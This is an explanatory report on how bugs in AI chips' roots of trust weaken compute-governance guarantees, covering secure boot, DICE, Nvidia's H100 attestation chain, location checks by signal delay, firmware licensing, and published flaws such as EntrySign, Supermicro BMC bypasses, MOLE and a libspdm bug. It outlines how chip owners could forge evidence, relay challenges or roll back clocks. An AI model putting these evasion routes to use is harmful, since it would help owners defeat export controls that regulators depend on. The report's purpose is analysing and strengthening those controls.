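# Which root-of-trust bugs break which AI chip governance guarantees

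## What do AI chip rules need a root of trust to guarantee?

AI chip governance uses advanced processors to control who builds powerful AI systems, and how. Export controls, its oldest form, restrict where the chips may go. Newer proposals would require each chip to supply evidence of which chip it is, what software it runs, where it is and how much work it has done, or to stop working if it lacks permission to run. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), because data and algorithms copy easily across borders, whereas chips are physical objects that one party can withhold from another. A few companies also dominate the supply of chips, among them Nvidia in design and the Taiwanese firm TSMC in fabrication.

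Ordinary software can report a false serial number or location as easily as a true one, so the proposals rely on a small security component inside the chip, called the root of trust. It consists of the hardware and first code that every later security check assumes are working correctly but does not verify. When the root of trust has a bug, some of what the chip reports or enforces becomes unreliable, and which part depends on the bug.

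### From boot ROM to signed evidence

A root of trust relies mainly on two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different fingerprint. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge one.

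When a chip powers on, it first runs the boot ROM, code that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon and that no update can replace. The boot ROM loads the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip), checks the vendor's signature on it, and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each piece of firmware then does the same for the next. This process is called secure boot.

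Secure boot blocks firmware that the vendor never signed, but it still accepts old signed firmware with known flaws. If version 4 has a serious flaw that version 5 fixes, the signature on version 4 remains valid, so an owner who wants to exploit the flaw can reinstall version 4. Rollback protection prevents this by having the chip record the lowest version it may run and refuse anything older. That minimum can be raised but never lowered, often because it is stored in fuses that the chip can blow but not restore.

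All of that happens inside the chip, where a remote regulator can't see it. Attestation reports the result to the outside. During start-up, each stage measures the next by computing a hash of its code before running it. On request, the chip signs these measurements and sends them to a verifier, which checks the evidence and decides whether to accept it. The verifier must also know that the signing key belongs to a real chip. The manufacturer therefore gives each chip its own device key and issues a certificate for it, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a genuine product. Further certificates authenticate the signer of the first, in a chain that ends at a root certificate the verifier already holds. To make sure the answer is new, the verifier sends a random number, called a challenge, and the chip includes it in what it signs. Without a fresh challenge, an owner could record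 a good answer, load different firmware and replay the recording.

A weakness remains, because a measurement is only as honest as the code that takes it. A standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, addresses this by tying the measurement to the key itself. Its name is DICE, for Device Identifier Composition Engine. The manufacturer puts a random secret, S₀, into each chip, where only the first boot code can read it. That code hashes the next stage of firmware, C₁, and mixes the hash H(C₁) with the secret through a one-way function F:

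S₁ = F(S₀, H(C₁))

It then blocks access to S₀ until the next restart and passes S₁ to C₁. Each stage does the same for the next, so Sₙ₊₁ = F(Sₙ, H(Cₙ₊₁)). The chip makes its signing keys from these secrets.

Changing one bit of C₁ changes S₁ and every secret after it, so modified firmware cannot produce the key that the verifier expects, whatever it writes in its report. This holds only if each stage hashes the code it actually launches and erases its secret before handing over control to the next. Even then, an attacker who exploits a flaw in code that the vendor signed and the verifier accepts can take over a stage while it runs, obtain that stage's secret, and compute the later ones for any firmware they choose.

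### Nvidia's boot chain

The H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, shows how these parts fit together in a product. It is a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip that trains most large AI models. Nvidia publishes little about the chip's internals, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the chain together from open-source driver code, intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU, Nvidia's patents, and an Nvidia engineer's post on a developer forum.

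Besides its main computing cores, the GPU contains several small processors that manage and protect it. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Its boot ROM checks the signature on its firmware, and on boards with a separate Microchip security controller, that controller also checks the firmware. The GPU System Processor, which initialises the GPU and manages its resources, starts next. The driver on the host computer places this processor's firmware in ordinary system memory and sends the Foundation Security Processor a message with the memory address, hashes, public keys and signatures. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first image, verifies its signature and lets it run. That image then loads and verifies the larger program that manages the GPU. The last processor in the chain is a secure processor called SEC2, which, according to Nvidia's patents, produces the attestation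 report.

This firmware comes from the host machine, and for governance purposes the owner controls that machine. Only signature checks stop the owner from loading firmware of their choosing. The owner can also install an old driver that contains old signed firmware, which only rollback protection can block.

To identify each chip, Nvidia burns a unique Device Identity Key into its fuses during manufacture. The GPU derives a second key, the Attestation Key, from a fused secret and measurements of certain firmware, in a way similar to DICE. The Device Identity Key, which does not change with the firmware, signs the certificate for the Attestation Key. The Attestation Key signs the reports, so everything a verifier believes about the chip depends on the Device Identity Key.

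Gu and colleagues traced the verifier's next steps. It collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver, and replaces the root certificate with its own copy, since a tampered driver could supply a false one. It then checks with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain. It fetches the report only after this check. The report holds 64 measurement records and the version details of the driver and firmware. The verifier uses those details to download Nvidia's list of expected measurements, checks the list's signature and compares the list with the measurements in the report. If any measurement doesn't match, it determines that the GPU is not in the expected state.

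Some of this is still guesswork. According to an Nvidia conference talk, the Foundation Security Processor performs attestation, but according to the patents, SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant because both processors sit inside the trusted boundary. That is fair for their purpose, but the difference matters for working out what a given bug breaks, because a flaw in one processor's code exposes the device key only if that processor can access the key. Gu and colleagues also scanned the GPU's control registers in protected mode and found 1,042 fields that still returned non-zero values to the host. Nvidia has not documented what most such registers do. A regulator who relied on this root of trust today would depend largely on Nvidia's account of it.

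### Five guarantees and what each rests on

Chip rules ask for five different things, and the conditions behind them differ.

| Guarantee | What a regulator wants to rely on | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The answer comes from one particular, genuine chip | Only this chip can use its device key |
| Firmware state | The chip runs firmware that the verifier accepts | Identity, plus an honest and fresh measurement |
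| Location | The chip is within a known distance of a known place | Identity, plus a bound on signal delay |
| Usage reporting | The chip did the work it reports and no more | Firmware state, plus complete counters |
| Enforcement | The chip refuses work that its rules forbid | The check runs, and its licence key, counter and clock are intact |

The identity condition is about who can use the key, rather than who knows it, because an attacker can impersonate a chip either way. A key is a number, so anyone who learns it can answer as that chip from any computer. An attacker who never learns the key can deceive a verifier just as well by getting the chip to sign whatever the attacker supplies. Location, firmware state and usage reporting all depend on identity, so if identity fails, they fail too.

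A start-up measurement of firmware state describes only the code that the chip loaded at that point. If an attacker later exploits a flaw and changes the code running in memory, the measurement stays the same and the chip keeps producing valid evidence. A matching measurement also shows only that the firmware is on the verifier's list, not that it is secure. If the list still includes a version with a known vulnerability, chips running that version will pass.

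#### The delay bound

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes time t and the signal moves at speed v, the chip is at most v × t / 2 from the landmark.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way, puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark if the signal travels through optical fibre, where light covers about 200 km per millisecond. The radius grows to 1,500 km if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The verifier should use the larger radius against a determined owner, because radio links carry signals at close to the vacuum speed and the verifier does not control the last stretch of the route.

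Whether the verifier assumes the speed of light in fibre or in vacuum can decide whether a check is useful. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. If a chip answers a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds, either speed rules out Hainan. At 14 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 1,400 km away at the fibre speed, which still rules out Hainan, but up to 2,100 km away at the vacuum speed, which does not. The time the chip spends computing its signature also loosens the bound, by up to 150 km per millisecond, and the verifier can safely subtract that time only if it knows the chip cannot sign any faster.

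An owner can make a chip look further away than it is by delaying its answer, but this gains a smuggler only an inconclusive result. To make the chip look nearer, the answer would have to travel faster than light. However, the timing locates whichever device holds the key, so an owner who has extracted the key can leave a decoy near the landmark while the real chip works elsewhere. The landmark must also be where the verifier thinks it is and have an accurate clock.

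#### Counting and refusing

For usage reporting, "complete" means that every operation the rule covers passes through the counter, no restart wipes the counter, and the reports leave no gap in time. Such rules also add up work across many chips. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible figure for an H100, that much work takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. Tampering with the counters on a hundred of those chips would barely change the total, but a flaw that let every chip of one model count only half its work could hide a training run of up to twice the reporting threshold.

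Enforcement differs from the other four guarantees because the chip itself makes the decision, with no outside party to judge the evidence. In the offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip performs certain operations only if it holds a valid licence. The chip checks the licence against the licensor's public key, so an attacker who replaces that key can issue licences at will. An attacker can also make a licence last indefinitely by resetting the counter if the licence covers a fixed amount of work, or by stopping the clock if it has an expiry date. An attacker who can make the chip skip the check doesn't need to tamper with the key, the counter or the clock. Firmware-based licensing designs arrange these parts differently, but all of them need the check to run.

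A chip can also pass one kind of test and fail another. If a bug skips the licence check but the device key is safe, the chip can still prove its identity. If the key has leaked, the licence check may still work, but nobody can be sure where the chip is.

### When the owner is the attacker

Most security hardware protects its owner, as a phone's root of trust protects the buyer from thieves and malicious software. Nvidia designed the H100's protections instead for a customer who rents a GPU in someone else's data centre and wants to keep data secret from the company that runs it. According to Gu and colleagues, the design assumes that an attacker may control the host computer, watch and alter traffic between the processor and the GPU, install other firmware, and pull the GPU out of its slot. The design does not cover attackers who open the chip's package to probe its internal wiring, because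 modern packaging makes this difficult and likely to ruin the silicon.

Chip governance resembles pay-television cards and games consoles more than phones, because the person holding the device may be the one it is supposed to restrain. A smuggler or a sanctioned laboratory owns the chip and can keep it in a private room for years, with full control of its power supply, temperature and network connection. The risk of ruining a chip strongly deters someone who needs the secrets in one specific GPU, but it deters an owner of ten thousand GPUs much less, because they can lose a few dozen while learning how the attack works. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want the mechanisms to withstand physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. That goes well beyond what the H100's designers set out to resist.

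A second difficulty is that a chip may stop responding. Confidential computing, the industry's name for the rented-GPU arrangement, does not guarantee that the GPU will stay available, and whoever controls the host can cut it off at any time. This does little harm to a renter, who stops sending the GPU data. But a regulator cannot tell whether the chip has a broken network cable or has been diverted to another country, where it may be running at full speed for a new owner. The root of trust cannot make a chip respond. Only a rule that sets consequences for owners of unresponsive chips, or a chip that stops working when it loses contact, can do that.

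A regulator also has to run the verifier on its own server, or at least on one the owner can't control, because an owner who controls the verifier can make it approve anything. In the setup that Gu and colleagues studied, the verifier instead runs on the renter's side, inside a protected virtual machine next to the GPU.

How strong these guarantees must be depends on what governments would give up in exchange. If location checks merely add to customs inspections and export licences, a check that catches careless smugglers is already useful. O'Gara and colleagues also raise the possibility that reliable mechanisms could let governments relax export controls, though they concede that this might take an extremely high level of confidence. If governments did relax controls on that basis, a bug that would be tolerable in a supplementary check could be disastrous.

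### What the rules require in December 2026

The requirement closest to taking effect comes from a company, Nvidia, which said on 30 November 2026 that it would make some overseas neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) run a tool called Fleet Intelligence. CBS News, in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, reported that the tool verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia will also check customer sites after delivery. Nvidia says the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, roughly the number that O'Gara and colleagues give for training a single frontier AI system. TechRadar, in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, noted that Nvidia had not disclosed a specific enforcement procedure or any penalty for providers that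 fail to comply.

Fleet Intelligence relies on a root of trust only on newer chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the tool as an open-source program that runs on the provider's servers, reads operating data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also provides cryptographic attestation of the hardware and its configuration. It does not do this on Hopper chips such as the H100, although the H100 has the necessary keys. A provider could therefore lie about its Hopper chips by altering the software on its own servers, without exploiting a bug in the root of trust.

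The method for establishing location is less clear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a combination of server data and communication delay, but TecnoAndroid reported that Nvidia had not specified the method it would use in audits or a start date. Until Nvidia publishes the details, it is unsafe to assume that the tool sets a maximum delay for answers signed with a device key.

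The Chip Security Act would put a duty into US law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), expected that version to require ten more full-time-equivalent staff at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and cost $12 million up to 2031. By early December the bill was close to passage. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval negotiators needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Her sources said that the Chip Security Act had changed little and that Congress might release the final text within days.

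The most detailed recent wording is an amendment that the bill's Republican sponsor offered to the House version of the defence bill in June, Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The final text may depart from it. It gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism" capable of showing whether someone has illegally diverted them. The term is broad. It covers periodic on-site audits, periodic written declarations by trusted companies that their chips are all accounted for, and location checks by signal timing through "a trusted landmark server", along with any other method that the Secretary finds reliable enough. (The bill calls the company declarations "attestations", but they are statements by people, with no cryptography involved.)

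Only the landmark option necessarily depends on a root of trust. If the Commerce Department settled for audits and declarations, a boot ROM bug would undermine what the law required only where an inspector relied on a chip's own evidence that it was genuine. There are reasons to expect at least some use of timing. Infobae, an Argentine news site relaying reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, described it as the hardest option to evade and said the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, had found it the cheapest. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told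 Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Two clauses in Huizenga's text affect the root of trust. Under one, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. The first generation of checks would then have to run on the keys and boot ROMs that chips already have, including any flaws in them. Under the other, nothing directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This clause leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers unchanged, so it is narrower than a ban. The Act therefore requires location verification, which depends on chip identity, but does not require chips to shut themselves off or otherwise enforce the rules.

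The June text is weaker on tampering than the March committee version. The March version, quoted in Rehman's (2026) *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, called for a final rule that "includes" a duty to tell the Commerce Department when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location or when there is evidence of tampering. Under the June text, the rule "may include" such a duty. The June text still requires the Secretary to assess possible improvements to the mechanisms and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale, within two years of enactment and annually for three years after that. Any stronger mechanism that came out of the first assessment could take another two years to become mandatory, or until about four years after enactment.

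Enforcement by the chip itself has so far only been announced. Infobae reported that Foster plans to propose a stricter measure in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and require each processor to verify its licence before connecting. Infobae did not specify whether the chip would consult a server or check a stored licence by itself. With a stored licence, enforcement would depend heavily on the chip's own counter and clock. A server could keep the count and the time, but the chip would still have to enforce a refusal, and the code that does so would run on hardware in the owner's possession.

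## Which bugs let a chip make false statements that pass verification?

Without extracting the device key, an owner can deceive a regulator by obtaining evidence that is validly signed but wrong. This happens when the chip runs altered firmware but measures it as genuine, or when the verifier or its protocol accepts the wrong party or out-of-date evidence. Sometimes every signed statement is true but describes a different machine from the one under inspection.

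The best public examples come from server processors, server management controllers and phone graphics chips. They show how such checks fail, but not how often the checks in AI accelerators fail.

### Altered firmware that passes as genuine

AMD's Zen processors run many servers, including the H100 machine that Gu and colleagues tested. Their lowest layer of code, the microcode, defines how the processor carries out its more complex instructions. A loader in the processor's ROM is supposed to accept only microcode patches that AMD has signed. In September 2024 a Google team told AMD that it could bypass this check. The flaw is called EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161). The team had made its own working patches for Zen 1 to Zen 4, according to Google's advisory, which Solar Designer (2025) forwarded to a security mailing list in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*.

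The loader needed a hash function to recognise AMD's public key and to take a fingerprint of the patch. AMD used CMAC for both. CMAC is a message authentication code, which lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes to a message made by anyone without the key. Someone who has the key can follow the intermediate steps of the calculation and adjust a different message until it gives the same result. A proper hash function makes that infeasible, even for people who know everything about how it works.

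Every Zen processor has to hold the same CMAC key, so a single leak would expose them all. According to the technical write-up that Solar Designer quoted a month later, the key in an old Zen 1 processor was the example key published in a US standard for CMAC, and AMD reused it until at least Zen 4. With that key, the Google team could forge both a public key and a patch that the loader accepted as AMD's.

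According to Google's advisory, forged microcode could break SEV-SNP, the AMD technology that shields a rented virtual machine from whoever runs the server. It could also compromise Dynamic Root of Trust Measurement, which takes a fresh measurement of software after start-up. An attacker who controls the microcode can change how the processor behaves during that measurement. Google's public demonstration made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time, but Google kept it harmless by marking the result as invalid so that correctly written software would discard it. In June 2025, MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) repeated AMD's statement that it had received no reports of the attack on any system.

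AMD sent its customers a fix in December 2024, and the two companies disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025. The fix gives the loader a secure hash function. AMD also updated its Secure Processor, a separate security core, to install the new check before the main cores can load a tampered patch. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix therefore needs new start-up firmware from the server's manufacturer, not just an operating-system update. AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors in April 2025.

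SEV-SNP attestation reports include version numbers that increase when the fix is installed, so a remote verifier can check for it. AMD's bulletin lists the required values for two server generations, Milan and Genoa. A verifier that requires these values can reject unpatched machines, and signing keys tied to the firmware version make this check harder to evade. The Naples and Rome generations predate SEV-SNP, so their owners cannot use these reports to prove they have installed the patch.

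Linux developers added a check, listed among Ubuntu's kernel changes, that allows only AMD patches whose fingerprints under SHA-256, a sound hash function, match known values. This stops the forgeries, because a forged patch that matches a genuine one under CMAC will not match it under SHA-256. The check protects an owner from intruders, but an owner who wants to load a forged patch can run a kernel without it. A regulator would benefit only if the root of trust itself computed a sound hash of the patch and included it in the signed evidence.

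#### Hashing the wrong bytes

A sound hash function does not help if the chip applies it to the wrong bytes. Several Supermicro servers had this problem in the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer through which administrators control the server remotely. The firmware file contains a table of its regions, which determines which ones the signature covers. Before installing new firmware, the controller hashes those regions one after another and checks the signature against the result (Ivanov 2025, *Broken Trust*, an analysis for the security company Binarly).

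The table comes from the file being checked, so an attacker can move the genuine content to unused space in the file, change the table to point there, and put their own code where the controller boots. The controller then hashes the genuine bytes, finds the signature valid and runs the attacker's code. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits the discovery to Alexander Tereshkin of Nvidia's offensive security team. The flaw became public in January 2025 as CVE-2024-10237.

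Supermicro's first fix restricted where the table could place regions and which regions it could mark as signed, but did not check that the table itself was genuine. The controller still searched the file for a table and used the first one it found, so Binarly's researchers put their own table ahead of the original. Its single entry met both restrictions and covered all the genuine content. This bypass is CVE-2025-7937.

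A related flaw, CVE-2025-6198, affected a board that Supermicro advertises as having a root of trust. The board checked new firmware in an isolated environment but relied on the uploaded table in the same way. At the next start, its root of trust checked only the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. Binarly had altered the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the altered kernel ran undetected. The researchers could also return the board to older firmware, so it lacked effective rollback protection.

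The next round of fixes also failed. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, found that one of them had removed the earlier restrictions while adding new ones. The new checks required the table to list its own location, but a token entry satisfied them. In January 2026, after more than a year and three rounds of patches, Supermicro released versions that Ivanov judges to resolve the problem. In those versions, any change to the table changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. Supermicro has still not replaced its signing keys, so the flawed versions still have valid signatures and fail to install only because they break the new layout rules. On one of the boards, the new checks run in the controller's ordinary operating system, so an attacker with full control of that system might be able to bypass them.

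The same mistake would defeat DICE. If a chip's first boot code relied on such a table to compute H(C₁), altered firmware would receive the genuine version's secret S₁. It could then derive the genuine signing keys, and a verifier would not detect the alteration.

#### Firmware that nobody checks

*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes an attack called MOLE on Arm's Mali graphics chips. A microcontroller on the chip schedules the chip's tasks and manages its memory. The driver loads the microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary file, and the chip runs it without checking for a signature or verifying where it came from. An attacker who controls the operating system's kernel can substitute other firmware, copy out protected data at more than 40 megabytes per second, and change the results of AI models while the system appears to work normally.

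Sound attestation of the rest of the system would not reveal an attacker's change to a component that the measurements leave out. When a vendor says its chip attests to its firmware, a regulator therefore needs to know which of the chip's processors the measurements cover. Hasan suggests that MOLE-style attacks also threaten cloud accelerators, though the H100 at least verifies Nvidia's signature on the firmware that the driver supplies for its management processor.

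In Hasan's proposed defence, a privileged monitor verifies the Mali firmware's signature and version, then locks the memory that holds it so that nobody can swap the code between the check and its use. The reported delay averages 1.34 milliseconds, but Hasan measured it in a software emulation. Hasan also assumed that the attacker has no physical access to the device.

EntrySign, MOLE and the Supermicro flaws all require administrator or kernel privileges. That requirement lowers the usual severity score, which both AMD and Supermicro put at 7.2 out of 10. Under chip rules, however, it offers no protection, because the owner is the administrator. Confidential computing has the same problem, since its users are supposed to need to trust only the processor's maker, as heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* explains.

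### What still holds when firmware evidence is false

When altered firmware passes as genuine, the regulator can no longer rely on the reported firmware state or on usage reports. The altered firmware can supply any usage total, and the root of trust will sign it. A designer can limit the damage by building the usage counter in hardware and letting the signing processor read it directly. On a chip like the H100, the total would then bypass the large program that manages the GPU, so a bug in that program could not falsify it, although a bug in the signing processor's own code still could.

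#### Why a location bound can survive

Altered firmware that cannot read the device key cannot make a chip appear closer to a landmark than it is. Suppose an owner moves a chip to Hainan and wants it to pass a check at a landmark in Singapore, about 2,000 km away, that requires a signed response within 10 milliseconds. A helper device in Singapore can receive the challenge but cannot sign it, so it has to forward the challenge to Hainan and wait for the signature. That round trip takes at least 13 milliseconds, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip therefore fails the location check, although its firmware can still report a false version and a false workload.

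The altered firmware may sign faster than the genuine version, so the verifier should deduct only the minimum time the hardware needs to sign.

Delegation is a more serious threat. A chip often answers challenges with a second key that its device key has certified, as the H100 does with its Attestation Key. If altered firmware can make the device key certify a key that the attacker created elsewhere, a decoy in Singapore can hold that key and answer immediately. The location bound then fails as completely as if the device key had leaked. Preventing this requires hardware that derives the second key itself and certifies no other key.

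Whether altered firmware can reach the device key depends on how the designer divided up the chip. According to the patents that Gu and colleagues studied, only the SEC2 processor can access the H100's Device Identity Key. If the product follows the patents, a bug in the GPU's management program could falsify usage reports without affecting the location bound, but a bug in SEC2's code could compromise both.

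AMD's history is a reason not to assume such a separation. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) reported flaws in the firmware behind an earlier version of SEV that exposed private keys and let attackers fake the presence of SEV. AMD fixed the flaws, but the researchers argued that software fixes were not enough and the design had to change. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that an attacker who can run code in the Secure Processor of a Milan chip can extract the hardware root seed and forge attestation reports using only software. After such an extraction, a timing check measures the distance to whichever device holds the stolen secret.

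#### When enforcement fails too

A bug breaks enforcement only if it reaches the code that enforces the limit. Forged microcode in a host processor does not change a limit inside the GPU. Neither does altered firmware in a management controller, unless the rules rely on that controller to impose the limit, for instance by cutting power. A MOLE-style attack is more dangerous because a designer might well put the code that refuses certain work in the microcontroller that schedules work, which is the component the attacker replaces.

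A chip can also keep enforcing its limit correctly while its evidence is false. The regulator can then no longer confirm remotely that the limit is working, and would need an inspection or other evidence that does not depend on the chip's firmware.

### Flaws in the protocol or the verifier

The exchange between chip and verifier can go wrong even when the firmware is genuine and the measurements are correct. Many devices authenticate themselves using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standard. In SPDM, the requester starts the exchange and the device answers as the responder. On the H100, the driver is the requester, and the GPU System Processor hosts the responder. SPDM can also require mutual authentication, in which the requester must prove its identity to the device.

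libspdm, the sample implementation of SPDM, had a flaw in this part. Debian's *CVE-2023-31127* describes a library that can open a session with either a public-key exchange or a secret that both sides already share. In versions before 2.3.1, an attacker could begin with the public-key method, finish with the shared-secret method, and so skip the proof of identity that the device was supposed to demand. The mismatch should have made the session's cryptographic checks fail, but the library did not detect it.

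According to OSV's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023), the flaw affects only responders that support both methods and require mutual authentication. It does not affect requesters, and it is not in the SPDM standard itself. A regulator's server acting as requester could therefore still rely on a device's identity, measurements and timed answers. The risk was to the device, which could mistake a stranger for its authorised controller.

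The harm to chip governance would depend on what the chip accepts from its controller. The bug would not let an owner forge a signed licence, because the chip checks the signature however the licence arrives. But if the chip accepts unsigned instructions to set its clock, an owner posing as the controller could keep turning the clock back so that the chip kept treating an expired licence as valid. Enforcement would then fail even though every report to the regulator about the chip's identity and location stayed true.

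The reverse bug, in which the regulator's server accepts a device without properly checking its certificate, would do much broader damage because an ordinary computer could pose as any chip. Reports of identity, firmware state, location and usage would all become unreliable, although limits inside the real chips would keep working. But this bug would be far easier to fix, because the regulator would only have to update its own server, whereas a libspdm-style flaw needs a patch on every affected device, installed by the owners the rules are meant to restrain.

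#### Stale evidence and compromised verifiers

Evidence can also be out of date. A verifier that sends a fresh challenge but never checks that the answer contains it will accept a recording of an old answer. Even a newly signed answer can mislead if the verifier's list of acceptable firmware is old. In a 2022 case listed by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, platforms with known vulnerabilities kept their trusted status in attestation for months after the flaws became public, because the verifier did not act on the versions the chips had correctly reported.

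Even a diligent verifier will be unaware of some bugs until they are disclosed. Google and AMD knew about EntrySign for 131 days before they disclosed it, and for nearly three months of that time there was no fix for a verifier to require. Unless the vendor had told the regulator in confidence, a verifier would have unknowingly kept accepting vulnerable machines.

The verifier may also run on a compromised machine. In a mailing list discussion of EntrySign, Bachmeyer (2025) asked how a virtual machine could trust its own check of the attestation report if the attacker controlled the microcode. The Secure Processor signs the report, and EntrySign does not directly alter that processor, but the main cores check the signature. A forged patch could, in principle, make that check pass for any report. A verifier on a regulator's own server avoids this problem because its processor never loads the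 owner's patches.

Nvidia's arrangement for renters is more exposed, because the verifier runs in a protected virtual machine on the same server as the GPU. The H100 server that Gu and colleagues studied used AMD Genoa processors, a generation that EntrySign affects. They warn that an attacker who breaks into the protected virtual machine also effectively undermines the GPU's protection. AMD has since patched another flaw, called Fabricked. Uko reported in Tom's Hardware that it let malicious cloud hosts forge attestation reports. No chip rule mentions these processors, yet a bug in one could mislead anyone who relies on a check run on the same server as the GPU.

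### Genuine evidence from another machine

A chip's evidence can mislead a verifier even if nothing on the chip is broken. Suppose an owner has two servers, a clean one with an approved GPU and firmware, and a modified one. When a verifier contacts the modified server, it forwards the challenge to the clean server and passes back the answer. The signature is valid, the challenge is fresh and the measurements are true, but they describe the clean server. In the 2025 TEE.fail attack, researchers reused GPU evidence from another machine in this way. A timing check cannot show which of two servers in the same hall produced the answer.

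The harm from borrowed evidence depends on what the verifier is checking. A renter wants to know whether the remote machine is safe, and borrowed evidence could lead the renter to send secrets to an unprotected GPU. A regulator with a register of exported chips can request evidence tied to each chip's identity. An owner who has sold 20 of 1,000 registered chips cannot substitute evidence from the remaining 980, because it carries the wrong identities. But if the rules only required a data centre to show that it uses approved chips with approved firmware, without identifying each chip, one compliant server could supply the evidence for the whole data centre.

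The general remedy is to include in the signed evidence something that only the right session, machine or job can match.

To bind evidence to a session, the chip creates a temporary key pair and includes a hash of the public key in what it signs. The verifier encrypts its later messages to that key. A server in the middle can still forward those messages, but it can't read or answer them itself. The H100 already supports much of this. Its driver and the GPU agree on a master secret through SPDM and derive from it the keys that protect later traffic. If the attestation and the session belong to the same exchange, a renter knows that its data will go to the GPU that supplied the evidence. A regulator gains less, because the owner sends the GPU its work. The regulator can tell that its follow-up questions reach the same chip, but it learns nothing about the GPU in the modified server.

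To bind a GPU's evidence to a machine, the host processor could include a hash of the GPU's certificate in its own signed report, so that swapping either part would change the report. The GPU's evidence would then depend on a second root of trust, which can also fail, as EntrySign shows. The binding can also go out of date. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker may detach and reattach a GPU, or reassign it from one virtual machine to another. The verifier would have to request a new binding whenever the GPU restarts and treat the old one as expired.

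Binding to a workload matters when a developer claims to have trained a particular model on particular chips within a certain limit. Each chip would sign a hash of the program it ran, together with its counters and a job number, so the developer could not present an idle chip's low count as the count for the training run.

The firmware would have to produce these bindings, or at least supply the data for them, so altered firmware that passes as genuine could attach a false report to any session or job. Binding also covers only reported work, so a chip could run an unreported job between two reported ones. To detect it, the regulator would have to compare the sum of the reported jobs with the total on a counter that covers all of the chip's work.

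## Which bugs switch off usage limits?

A usage limit has three parts. A licence check determines whether the chip has permission to run, a meter counts how much of that permission it has used, and a gate stops useful work when none is left. An owner who defeats any of them can run the chip unrestricted and doesn't need to convince a verifier of anything.

If a chip's cores keep running until the firmware stops them, an owner can remove the usage limit by crashing the firmware after the licence check has passed. With a dead man's switch, the cores run only while they keep receiving permission, so a crash halts the chip.

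### Offline licensing by firmware update

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version of offline licensing that a vendor could send to chips already in use. Each licence is a small file that the regulator signs with a private key. It contains the number of clock cycles allowed, the identity of one chip and a licence number. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about eight days at 1.41 GHz, the top speed of Nvidia's older A100 chip.

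After secure boot, the chip follows four steps:

1. It looks in its storage for a licence and checks four things: the regulator's signature, that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is sensible (not negative, for instance).
2. If no licence passes, it asks for one and refuses all computation.
3. If a licence passes, the chip records the number as used, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work.
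4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Counting cycles avoids the need for a trustworthy clock, which a licence with an expiry date would require. A chip without a battery can't keep time while it is switched off, so on restart it has to get the date from outside, and the owner can supply an old one. But licences that count cycles never expire if they go unused. An owner who saved fifty of the eight-day licences could run a chip for more than a year after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

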